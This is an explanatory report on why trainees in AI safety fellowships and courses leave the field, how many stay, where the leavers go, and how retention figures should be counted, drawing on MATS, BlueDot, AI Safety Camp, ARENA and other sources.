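# Leaving AI safety for unrelated careers, earning to give and later returns

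## Why do people who trained for AI safety leave the field?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Much of it is technical research. OpenAI, which opened a fellowship for outside researchers in 2026, lists safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse among its priority areas. Fellows at Anthropic have studied how one model can pass a trait to another through number sequences that seem unrelated to the trait. Others work on policy and governance, which includes legal research, technical standards and advice to governments. A smaller group runs the field's organisations and training programmes.

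People in AI safety work for AI companies with safety teams, nonprofit research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, think tanks, universities and a few public bodies, notably the UK AI Security Institute. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants. Nobody has a firm count of the workforce. A commenter on Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time-equivalent jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and adds that the true total may be a few thousand higher.

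A trainee is anyone who has taken part in a course, fellowship or research programme meant to prepare people for AI safety work. An exit is a trainee's move into a main job outside AI safety, whether for a year or for good. Changing employers within the field does not count. For example, the research director who wrote *Reflections on AISI* was leaving the UK institute for family reasons but planned to start a nonprofit alignment organisation in California. An exit may lead to an unrelated career, which is a job whose purpose is neither AI safety nor building more capable AI, such as ordinary software engineering, trading or teaching. It may also lead to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful and should be counted separately in outcome figures. Earning to give means choosing a job partly for its pay in order to donate a substantial share of the income. A return means taking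 up AI safety work again after an exit.

### From a first course to a first post

Researchers have a fairly standard route into AI safety. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), a post announcing a residency from the training organisations Kairos and Constellation, lists the steps as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS and then a junior research job. BlueDot runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, and SPAR matches beginners with mentors for a part-time project. MATS is a large fellowship. Fellowships are selective, usually paid programmes lasting weeks or months, in which trainees do mentored research or policy work. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers ten weeks with mentors from leading AI companies and nonprofits, plus $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel.

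A fellowship does not guarantee a job. Roughly three quarters of MATS fellows continue into a six- to twelve-month extension, according to the same commenter on Hazell's post, and in 2024 the extension required an outside grant. Others apply for a PhD, a grant of their own or another fellowship. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. Many trainees therefore spend a year or two in temporary positions, reapplying every few months, before they find a stable job or stop looking.

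### Many trainees, few people to supervise them

MATS's admissions figures show how crowded the route has become. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), MATS co-director Ryan Kidd reported that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure covers everyone who submitted the first stage; the rate was about 7% among those who completed every stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026, or 5.7%, so the rate has not kept falling. Another 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked were placed on the waiting list.

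These rates measure competition for training, not jobs, and they overstate the number of disappointed people because one person can apply to several programmes. They may also be specific to MATS. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years because programmes had grown along with interest.

Kidd's growth figures bear more directly on employment. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS grow about 1.5-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows grow faster still, while the number of deployed researchers grows about 1.25-fold. At these rates, mentor applications would grow about fivefold over four years, and the number of deployed researchers about 2.4-fold. Kidd does not show how MATS arrived at the rates, and warns that the post as a whole is less substantiated than its author would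 like.

Many people finish AI safety fellowships each year. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* projects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 from about 20 programmes, plus some 300 fellows from programmes for other roles. The projection combines public and private information with extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. It includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, and it counts places, so a person who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice. It can't be compared directly with the estimate of 1,100 posts, which is a total at one point in time and not a yearly number. Even so, a field of a few thousand people would have to grow very quickly to give most of those fellows a permanent job.

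A shortage of senior people who can supervise junior ones limits hiring in AI safety more than money does. John Teichman of MATS found this in the last quarter of 2025, when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even if the organisation has funds to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision from the first day. They also rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, because a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare. The large AI companies fill many of their safety engineering posts from their existing staff. Several interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to shrink within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it.

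Teichman's findings synthesise impressions from organisations that MATS selected, and there were few governance interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reaches the same conclusion about the senior shortage, but much of its evidence comes from MATS's publications.

The shortage of supervisors also explains why trainees hear two messages that seem to contradict each other. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field will need more people in all kinds of roles. A trainee who has finished a fellowship and been rejected thirty times may find that hard to believe. But the field can need more people and still reject this trainee, because most of the unfilled posts require something the trainee does not yet have. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that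 research vacancies often draw dozens of qualified applicants, whereas vacancies for programme managers and other generalists may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Most fellowships prepare people for research, so their graduates compete for the posts that already have many qualified applicants.

Luck also plays a part. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and reviewers facing thousands of applications can give each one very little time. Some able people will be rejected for no good reason, so leaving the field doesn't always indicate a lack of ability.

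### Pushes: no offer, short grants, the wrong place

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is the clearest account of someone leaving because no one offered them a job. Its author, a software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree, gave up coding in 2023 and took a master's degree in international affairs to work on AI policy. The degree led to a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, a government internship and regular contact with a senior official who wanted summaries of safety research. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that was hiring. People in the field kept saying the developer sounded very well qualified, but none of the applications led to an interview. The developer stopped trying a year after the internship ended.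 They blame a scarcity of jobs in Canada, their lack of hard policy experience and a plan that depended on persuading employers they had a problem they did not see.

Failed applications take time and can discourage people. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is by an applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS alone, 13 of them on forms for particular mentors, and received no offer. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* describes an applicant who kept searching through effective altruism networks despite 50 rejections from 51 applications in sixteen months. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, argues that discouragement drives some people out of AI safety altogether. Almost every letter advised the applicant to try again next time, and a few offered little else.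 *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, by a career-changer who spent about seven months mainly on applications, recommends starting useful work without waiting to be accepted. This advice applies only to people with enough savings to live on, which many trainees lack.

Grants can fill the gap, but they are short. One MATS alumnus, answering the programme's alumni survey in 2024, had applied for years to any safety position compatible with their constraints, had tried living on short-term grants, and now found them "too stressful for me". *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a programmer who posts as rmoehn, describes what living on grants involves. Grants paid for nine months of independent research between January 2019 and January 2020, at about $5,000 a month. A freelancer has to use that money to cover social insurance, unpaid time for accounts and taxes, and a reserve for the months between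 grants. Getting the next grant depends on results and on good relations with people who can vouch for the work, and only a grant pays for the time that both require. After two funds refused another grant, rmoehn left the field.

Geography made things worse for rmoehn, who lived in southern Japan, knew of no alignment organisation that would hire a remote worker, and did not want to move for family reasons. Policy work restricts where people can live even more. US policy jobs usually require living in or near Washington and EU jobs require living in Brussels, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. Visa problems prevent others from starting at all. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* treats people with visa, location or funding problems separately, because their obstacle is unrelated to talent.

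### Choices: fit, doubt, strain and pay

Trainees also leave because they judge themselves a poor fit for the work. rmoehn had a good bachelor's degree in computer science and could write solid software, but knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers and disliked keeping up with current research. Such poor fit is hard to distinguish from poor preparation. In hindsight, rmoehn thought the biggest mistake had been chasing results and jobs from the start, because spending two years on the basics of machine learning first would have made the later research much faster.

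Some people also leave because they doubt their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with their work and what would have happened without it. A trainee who expects an employer to find someone equally good may conclude that taking the job would change little. The MATS alumnus who found grants too stressful had begun to have this doubt. It is reasonable in a field where dozens of qualified people apply for one job, but it may also be a result of rejection, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

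Another reason is strain. Spencer Greenberg, a researcher who writes on self-improvement, told 80,000 Hours about a 2026 survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Of those who answered, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because the work was psychologically difficult. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers from people who chose to respond, and the sample was not limited to AI safety. The respondents were also still working, so the survey doesn't show how many people actually leave because of strain. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) reports that a participant in the Kairos and Constellation residency also saw a fair amount of burnout there, and some isolation.

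Pay plays a smaller part in the first-person accounts than outsiders might expect. rmoehn observed that $5,000 a month sounds like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer, but the deciding factor was an aversion to income risk. After leaving, rmoehn considered spending three months on machine-learning skills and then looking for an engineering job that might lead back to alignment. The pandemic had just begun, and rmoehn took the quickest route to a software job instead. However, people who leave for a higher salary may be less inclined to write about it.

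Most people who leave are partly pushed out and partly choose to go. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the person would have stayed without the outside obstacle. When asked what more funding would have changed, rmoehn thought it would probably have meant continuing with research, especially with a collaborator who was stronger in mathematics. The Canadian developer wrote that progress in even one application would likely have made a difference. By their own accounts, both were pushed, although each also describes a choice (staying in Japan, refusing to put life on hold for another year) that someone else might have made differently.

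No source found so far measures how often each reason applies. Greenberg's survey comes closest, but it did not track people who left the field. The personal accounts are a poor guide to why a MATS graduate might leave, because they come from people who cared enough to explain themselves publicly, and neither of the two long ones mentions completing a selective fellowship. The commenter on Hazell's post could not find a census that separates stable jobs from fellowships, grants and unemployment. 80,000 Hours has collected something close to one since 2024 but, as far as the commenter could tell, has not published totals by employment status.

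## How many trainees leave, and what do they do instead?

About four in five participants in selective AI safety fellowships are still working in the field when someone later checks. MATS reports roughly this figure for its alumni, and a count across nine fellowships produced a similar one. The share is much lower for introductory courses, mostly because many of their participants never enter the field. Programmes publish far less about the people who leave, so it is easier to estimate how many leave than to find out what jobs they take.

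### What MATS alumni do

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of those surveyed. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to pursue the intended aims) or control (research on limiting the damage they can do if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

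That 78% includes people in very different situations. Internships end after a few months, and many independent researchers depend on short grants, which have driven others out of the field. Only about half of the respondents had a job or internship on alignment or control. Since finishing the programme, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

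Some of the answers MATS quotes come from people only loosely connected to the field. One was a postdoc working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. This counts as an exit, though the person might not call it leaving. Another had felt out of place in the community during the programme and had since become less involved, though they wondered whether this was for the better.

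The most detailed breakdown covers a much smaller group. Of the 36 fellows in MATS's four-month extension from April to July 2024, 18 responded to MATS about five months after it ended. MATS counted 61% of them as working full time on AI safety and another 22% as doing some safety-related work. Its percentages for their occupations work out to six people in independent research, four doing a PhD, one who had co-founded a research organisation, about three at established organisations, one building skills in industry outside AI safety, and three with no paid position.

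These 18 people had been selected for the extension, which accepted 72% of the fellows who applied and required a mentor's endorsement, a strong research plan and funding from elsewhere. Five months later, three were still unemployed, while one or two had taken a job outside the field. The exact number is unclear because the respondent who joined a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models) in a technical role unrelated to safety may be the same person as the one in industry. In the first months after a fellowship, unemployment may therefore be more common than leaving for another career. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its own support for people finishing the programme, and listed weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill or research experience among the usual causes.

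Few of the extension fellows ended up where they had hoped. Near the end of the programme, 16 of them described their plans, and about 43% named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier company and then did. Two who had planned on academia were in PhD programmes. A few had considered earning to give or working on a different cause.

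By the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, 446 fellows had been through MATS. It stated in the advertisement that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. If the 80% applies to all 446, about 90 people were doing something else. MATS did not explain there how it got the figure or what the remaining fifth were doing. The 80% is close to the 78% from 2024, but this is poor evidence that retention has held steady, because the later figure includes security work and covers alumni in general, not just those who answered a survey.

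MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, but the published results are too inconsistent to use. The table covers 106 respondents and implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier companies. Some people could be in both groups, for example on a safety team at Anthropic, but an overlap that large is hard to believe. The accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

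### Nine fellowships, 647 profiles

A wider count covers 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, ranging from technical research to AI policy and journalism: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, PIBBS and IAPS. One person compiled the profiles, partly with AI tools, and judged, without a formal definition, who was working in AI safety. By that judgment, roughly 80% were still in the field.

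The agreement with MATS is weaker evidence than it looks because 218 of the 647 profiles belong to MATS fellows. But if both figures are right, the other eight fellowships together keep people in the field about as well as MATS does. The compiler would be surprised if that were true of each one, and described the results as directional.

The data on further fellowships are more reliable, because profiles usually list them. Of the 647 people, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% at ERA, 19.4% at Talos and 14.9% at Pivotal, compared with 6.9% at MATS. Nobody from Tarbell or IAPS had done another, but those two had only 33 people between them. The 647 include people still in their fellowship, so the rate among those who have finished must be somewhat higher.

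Someone who takes a second fellowship hasn't left the field, but doesn't have a lasting job in it either. Some people may need six months of training where others need three, and a fellowship can be a way back for someone who has left. But a person can also be counted in the 80% for a year or two without being offered a permanent job by any employer in the field. ERA's high rate suggests that its fellows often treat it as an earlier step than MATS, although ERA is selective too.

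### How many go into capabilities work?

The answer ranges from about 1% to about 10%, depending on who is doing the counting and what they include.

The 1.4% in MATS's 2024 survey represents one person. MATS first published 7%, based on five people, then corrected it. Two of the five had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and two others had answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data for its statistics. Including the two late respondents would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considered that figure misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who had answered late.

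The categories also overlapped. Alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose alignment or control, and some also chose capabilities. One of the three people in the corrected list described a job that combined "alignment and pretraining", as quoted by MATS. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. Someone in that job may work partly on making models safer and partly on making them more powerful, so a tick-box survey can count the same person under safety or capabilities.

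MATS's longer-run career data show a higher share of alumni in capabilities work, with eight in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The ratio in the 2024 survey was 35 to 1, excluding independent researchers. Some alumni may have moved into capabilities work later, or the later data may include more of the people who never answered the survey. If the 8-to-1 ratio and the 80% figure describe the same alumni, about 10% of all alumni are in capabilities work and another 10% or so are doing something else, including unrelated careers, study in other subjects and looking for work.

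About 4.5% of people from the nine fellowships (around 30) worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. This figure counts people by employer, so it is only a rough proxy for capabilities work. It could include a lawyer or a recruiter at OpenAI, and it leaves out an engineer who improves models at a small start-up. The 4.5% and the 10% could therefore both be right.

People who follow these programmes disagree about how worrying such numbers are. One defence of MATS is that so few people work on safety that the field can gain ground even if half the graduates go into capabilities work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. One objection is that some alignment research also speeds up AI development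 by making systems more useful, so counting it entirely as safety work overstates the programme's benefit. The figures also don't show what these people would have done without the fellowship. Some might have joined a frontier company anyway, while others might have joined only because the fellowship made them employable there.

### Why an open course has a lower figure

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course took people at a much earlier stage. The organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place. They judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. They later looked everyone up online, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and concluded that 123 of the 342 (37%) were working on AI safety roughly full time.

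Most of the other 219 had never had a job in AI safety, so it would be wrong to describe them as a group that left. Some of the 342 may also have done little of the course, because the organisers did not reliably track attendance in 2022. The 37% mainly measures how many people entered the field, whereas MATS's 80% is closer to measuring how many stayed.

Selection accounts for much of the difference. BlueDot offered a place to about three quarters of its applicants. Kidd, commenting on an assessment of another programme, put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15%, and it has since fallen much further. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that many MATS applicants take a coding test and that some mentors set their own research tasks, one of which takes about ten hours. About 15% of fellows already have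 a PhD. Many of those accepted would have had a good chance of finding work in the field without MATS.

MATS also focuses more on helping committed people progress faster than on persuading newcomers. Kidd wrote that it emphasises "acceleration over conversion", partly because training a researcher takes a long time and many drop out along the way. A fellow has usually decided to work on AI safety before arriving and gives up about three months for the programme. Someone taking an introductory course may only want to find out whether the subject interests them. Deciding that it doesn't is a reasonable result, but it lowers the course's employment figure.

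According to Kidd in The Cognitive Revolution, job candidates need a piece of research with their name on it, technical skill, and references from people employers trust. A fellowship can provide the research and the references. An introductory course mostly teaches background knowledge, though it may help someone get into a fellowship later.

For these reasons, the gap between 37% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of a fellowship. A fairer comparison would require the number of MATS fellows who were already working in the field when they started. BlueDot's organisers recorded this for their own course, but MATS does not give it alongside its headline figures. BlueDot's organisers also made a more modest estimate of their effect. Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety since applying, 85 had already said they wanted to. The other 20, about 6% of the people offered a place, had expressed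 no interest in such a career, and the organisers believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

### AI Safety Camp and ARENA

A different method gave a similarly low figure for AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a research project for a few weeks with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, two of whose directors were alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin checked the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, the researchers counted eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

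Publications are a poor guide to who has left, though, because an engineer at a safety organisation may publish nothing and a software developer can write about alignment in their spare time. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Seventeen respondents (71%) had a job or a side project in AI safety, one had left the field, and one still hoped to enter it. These figures don't account for the other five. The 71% overstates employment in AI safety, because someone with a full-time job in finance could qualify through a side project. Holton and Yagudin listed why some participants never moved into the field as a question for further research.

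ARENA asks participants about jobs at the end of each course and publishes a report on each cohort. In the fifth cohort, eight people reported confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work. In the sixth, four had such offers and at least two others were in recruitment processes. In the seventh, four people were in recruitment, a further 24 were applying or planned to, and one more was working on alignment part time with no plans to go full time. In the eighth, six people had confirmed positions.

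These results come from the last days of a course, when almost everyone still intends to work in the field. In the eighth cohort, participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 during the programme. The people to follow up after a year would be the 24 in the seventh cohort who were applying or planning to apply, because by then they may well have come up against the hiring bar that Kidd described in The Cognitive Revolution.

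The nine-fellowship count includes ERA and Pivotal but gives no separate employment figure for either. It does not include SPAR or LASR Labs, a London research programme.

### Where the others go

These figures give a rough estimate of how many people from selective fellowships end up in unrelated careers. If the 8-to-1 ratio applies, excluding those in capabilities work from the missing fifth of MATS alumni leaves about 10% of all alumni. Excluding people at frontier companies leaves about 15% of the nine fellowships' participants. Both figures include people who are studying something else or have no job, so the share in unrelated careers is probably below 15% and may be below 10%. It could rise as more of the recent fellows' extensions and grants end.

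None of these counts shows how many alumni became software engineers, traders or teachers. Software is a likely destination for technical people. The independent researcher rmoehn moved into software after running out of grants, and Kidd has suggested that many applicants rejected by AI safety programmes would do best to take a computer science PhD or a job at an ordinary technology company. Kidd added that this can be "deeply unsatisfying" for people who expect very powerful AI soon. But advice to rejected applicants doesn't show what fellows do after leaving.

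The table gives the destinations for each group. "No breakdown" means that the figure was published without one.

| Group | Working in AI safety | Capabilities work or frontier company | Other destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 survey (72 replies) | 78%, including 29% in independent research | 1.4% | No total for unrelated careers |
| MATS extension, late 2024 (18 replies) | 61% full time, 22% in part | One person at a frontier company, not in safety | One person in other industry (possibly the same one), three unemployed |
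| MATS alumni, advertisement for summer 2026 | About 80% | About 10%, if the 8-to-1 ratio applies | No breakdown |
| Nine fellowships (647 profiles) | Roughly 80% | About 4.5% at frontier companies outside safety teams | No breakdown; 11.1% did another fellowship |
| BlueDot, 2022 course (342 places offered) | 37% about full time | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| AI Safety Camp survey (24 replies) | 71%, including side projects | No breakdown | One person had left; no jobs listed |
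| ARENA, fifth to eighth cohorts | Four to eight confirmed offers at the end of three cohorts; four people in recruitment in the seventh | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| ERA and Pivotal | No separate figure | No separate figure | 20.2% and 14.9% did another fellowship |
| SPAR and LASR Labs | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |

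## How are exits counted, and how far off could the figures be?

The claim that about four in five fellows stay in AI safety could be far off. MATS's 2024 survey alone is consistent with any share from 36% to 90%, depending on what the alumni who didn't reply were doing. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey doesn't rule out 60%.

Most programmes publish too little for anyone to work out even a range. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and had no stake in any of them. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Some of the highest figures appeared only in promotional material, such as LASR Labs's 90% in recruitment posts and Talos's 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Funders may know more than is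 public, however. A commenter from MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results.

### Who is in the denominator?

A retention rate divides the people still in the field by some larger group, and programmes choose that group differently. MATS's 2024 survey covered people who had completed one of its first four programmes, so it excluded anyone who dropped out. MATS's home page in autumn 2026, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, reports that 80% of alumni are in the field but gives no date, number of people or method.

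For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 profiles from nine fellowships, but could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay found 218 profiles for MATS, which had 446 alumni by early 2026, and 62 for Talos, which had 83. The dates don't match exactly, but Clay probably found about half of the MATS alumni and three quarters of the Talos alumni.

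The missing people may well include a higher share of leavers, because a researcher applying for safety jobs has more reason to list a fellowship than a trader or a teacher does. Clay's profiles also include current participants, who are in the field by definition. Both problems would make the 80% figure too high.

### What non-respondents could change

The 72 MATS alumni who responded were 46% of those surveyed, so the survey covered about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents (78%) reported safety work, and the other 85 alumni did not reply. The true share working in safety was therefore between 36% (56 out of 157), if none of the 85 was in the field, and 90% (141 out of 157), if all of them were.

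This range is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of alumni didn't reply, so only finding more of them, rather than asking better questions, would narrow it.

Some figures in the range are more plausible than others. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall share would be about 57%. For the share to reach 80%, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents would have to be doing safety work, a slightly higher rate than among the people who replied. This is possible, since busy researchers may ignore surveys too, but people who have left the field usually have less interest in answering questions from a programme they did years ago.

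Holton and Yagudin published a worst case of this kind for AI Safety Camp. Four of their 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it had been pivotal for none of the other participants, the rate would fall to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. They considered the 7.9% from their search of publication records more reasonable. The survey also found that 71% of respondents had a job or side project in AI safety, but this is almost meaningless as an estimate for all participants, because the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 97% depending on those who didn't respond.

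The inconsistent online analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, whose authorship is unclear, also shows how misleading a small group of volunteers can be. It splits respondents into cohorts of 4 to 20 people. All four respondents whose latest cohort was the 2024 extension are listed as working both at an AI safety organisation and at a frontier company. Yet in MATS's late-2024 follow-up of the same extension, only one of 18 people had joined a frontier company. Some may have found such jobs since, but four volunteers from a group of 36 can't show how the rest were doing.

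The analysis also treats blank answers as "no", so a person who skipped the funding question counts as having received no funding. This lowers the figures, while opt-in bias raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Looking people up instead

A programme can narrow the range by looking up every name on its own list of alumni. MATS said in 2024 that its staff were doing this, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If they could trace 140 of the 157 early alumni, only 17 would remain unknown and the range would shrink from 54 percentage points to 11. The search has to start from the programme's list, because Clay's started from LinkedIn and so left the people it missed out of the calculation.

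Looking people up also introduces errors. Profiles go out of date, and someone who has lost a job may leave it listed as current for months. A title such as "research engineer" at Anthropic doesn't show whether the person works on safety. An "independent researcher" may have a funded full-time project or may just write an occasional blog post between applications. Clay settled such cases informally. Having a second person judge the same profiles without seeing Clay's answers would have shown how often the two disagreed.

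Searches can also miss people who do work in safety. BlueDot's organisers looked for signs of safety work among all 342 people offered a place on their 2022 course, so a policy adviser with no public profile could have been counted as outside the field. Staff and mentors can fill some of these gaps, but they know most about the people who stayed in touch. It would be sensible to look everyone up first, then write to the people whose situation is unclear.

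### What counts as AI safety work?

Even with perfect information about everyone, the exit rate would depend on how an exit is defined. For the 18 people who responded to MATS after the 2024 extension, different definitions produce very different rates. The numbers below come from MATS's rounded percentages.

| Who counts as working in AI safety | People | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of established organisations, and one founder | 4 | 22% |
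| The same, plus independent researchers | 10 | 56% |
| The same, plus PhD students | 14 | 78% |
| The same, plus one person building skills in another industry | 15 | 83% |

MATS apparently counts the person building skills in an industry outside AI safety as doing safety work, because its categories (full-time safety work, some safety-related work and unemployment) account for all 18 people. That may be fair if the person kept up a safety project in the evenings. But if an exit means moving into a main job outside the field, this person counts as an exit.

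Independent research is the hardest case, because it covers six of the 18. Someone with a year's grant and a research plan is working in AI safety in any useful sense. When the grant ends, they may carry on unpaid, and people can disagree about when they stopped being a researcher and became unemployed. Whoever does the count could require either outside funding or a minimum number of hours a week, as long as they state which.

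Whether a PhD student counts as having left AI safety depends on their research subject, which can change. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project. That project would count as staying in the field, but if it didn't work out, they may have moved to another subject while remaining at Imperial.

Unemployed people belong in neither group. They haven't moved into another career, but counting them as retained would hide the difficulty finding work that causes many exits. Universities already report them separately. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2025 MADS Employment Report* (2025), which covers an online data science degree, lists 22% of graduates with known outcomes as still looking for a data science job. The school knew the outcomes of only 151 of its 319 graduates (47%), about the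 same share as in MATS's 2024 survey.

People's own labels for their work aren't conclusive either. One of the three early MATS alumni who ticked "capabilities" described the job as "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which most people would call safety work. Publication counts can also be ambiguous. Of the 101 AI Safety Camp participants whom Holton and Yagudin traced, 67 had written about AI or AI safety, including in blog posts, but much of that writing could have been about AI in general.

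### People who leave and come back

A snapshot counts the people in the field on one day and misses the movement in and out. In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, 30 leave over three years, and 10 of those 30 return by the end of the third. A survey at that point would show 80% retention, although 30% had left at some time. It would show the same 80% for a cohort in which 20 people left and none returned, so a trainee wondering whether leaving is final can't learn from the figure how many leavers come back.

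The wording of a figure can hide exits. LASR states in its posts that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". Read literally, this includes anyone who has ever held such a job, so the figure would stay at 90% even if half of them had since left the field. It isn't comparable with a figure for people working in the field now.

Dated job histories would solve much of this. A programme could use them to draw a survival curve, which medical researchers use to show the share of patients still alive at each point after treatment. The curve would start at 100% when the fellowship ends and fall each time someone takes a main job outside the field. A person who spends six months looking for work and then becomes a software engineer would count as an exit at month six.

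The method also accounts for recent cohorts, which make a snapshot look better because their members have had less time to leave. Suppose the 30 people in the invented cohort left at a steady rate of 10 a year, and a newer cohort of 100, who finished one year ago, has also lost 10. In a snapshot taken now, 170 of the 200 are in the field, or 85%, even though both cohorts lost 10 people in their first year.

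A survival curve compares the people who leave in each year only with those whom the programme could observe for that year. If n people are still in the field at the start of a year and d of them leave during it, the share who stay is 1 − d/n. Multiplying the yearly shares gives the curve:

- In the first year 20 of 200 leave, so 90% remain.
- In the second year only the older cohort has been out long enough to count. Ten of its remaining 90 leave, and the curve falls to 80%.
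- In the third year 10 of 80 leave, and it falls to 70%.

The result is the 70% who have never left, and newcomers don't inflate this figure. Measuring returns requires a second curve, which starts on the day each person leaves and rises as people come back. Recent cases are a problem here too, because someone who left two months ago has hardly had time to return.

This matters for MATS because the programme is growing quickly. Its alumni count rose from 446, the figure mentioned on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, to more than 527 on its home page later that year, so at least 15% of the total was new. MATS also admits over 80% of the fellows who apply to its extension, so many of the newest alumni may count as working in the field because MATS is supporting them. MATS reported that 80% of alumni were working in the field with both totals, so either the rate hardly changed or MATS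 didn't recalculate it.

Survival curves that combine cohorts assume that new fellows will leave at the same rate as earlier ones, which is doubtful given how much competition for posts has changed. Separate curves for each cohort avoid this assumption, but they would be noisy with only a few dozen people in each. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions the LinkedIn data could answer, and has offered data access to people who want to work on them.

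### Would they have stayed anyway?

A programme's retention rate includes people who would have been in the field without it. Suppose that 80% of a fellowship's alumni are in the field, but so are 75% of similar people it turned away. Suppose also that 40% of people who took an introductory course are in the field, compared with 20% of similar people who never took it. The fellowship then adds 5 people to the field per hundred participants, while the course adds 20, despite its much lower retention rate.

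Thomas-Walters found no published comparison of this kind from any of the 17 programmes. Those that mentioned a counterfactual had asked participants to estimate it themselves. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered alignment research anyway. MATS's high retention may therefore be due in large part to whom it selects. But willingness to work unpaid for ten weeks is weak evidence that someone would have entered the field without MATS, because they might still have lacked the mentor or references that led to a job.

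Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which would compare the lowest-scoring applicants who got in with the highest-scoring ones who didn't. The method relies on the two groups being almost equally able. A senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale provide some support for this. The changes between first impression and later judgement had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so a gap of a few tenths of a point at the cut-off is weak evidence of a difference in ability. The study would measure whether applicants were doing full-time safety work 18 months after the decision, which researchers could mostly check online.

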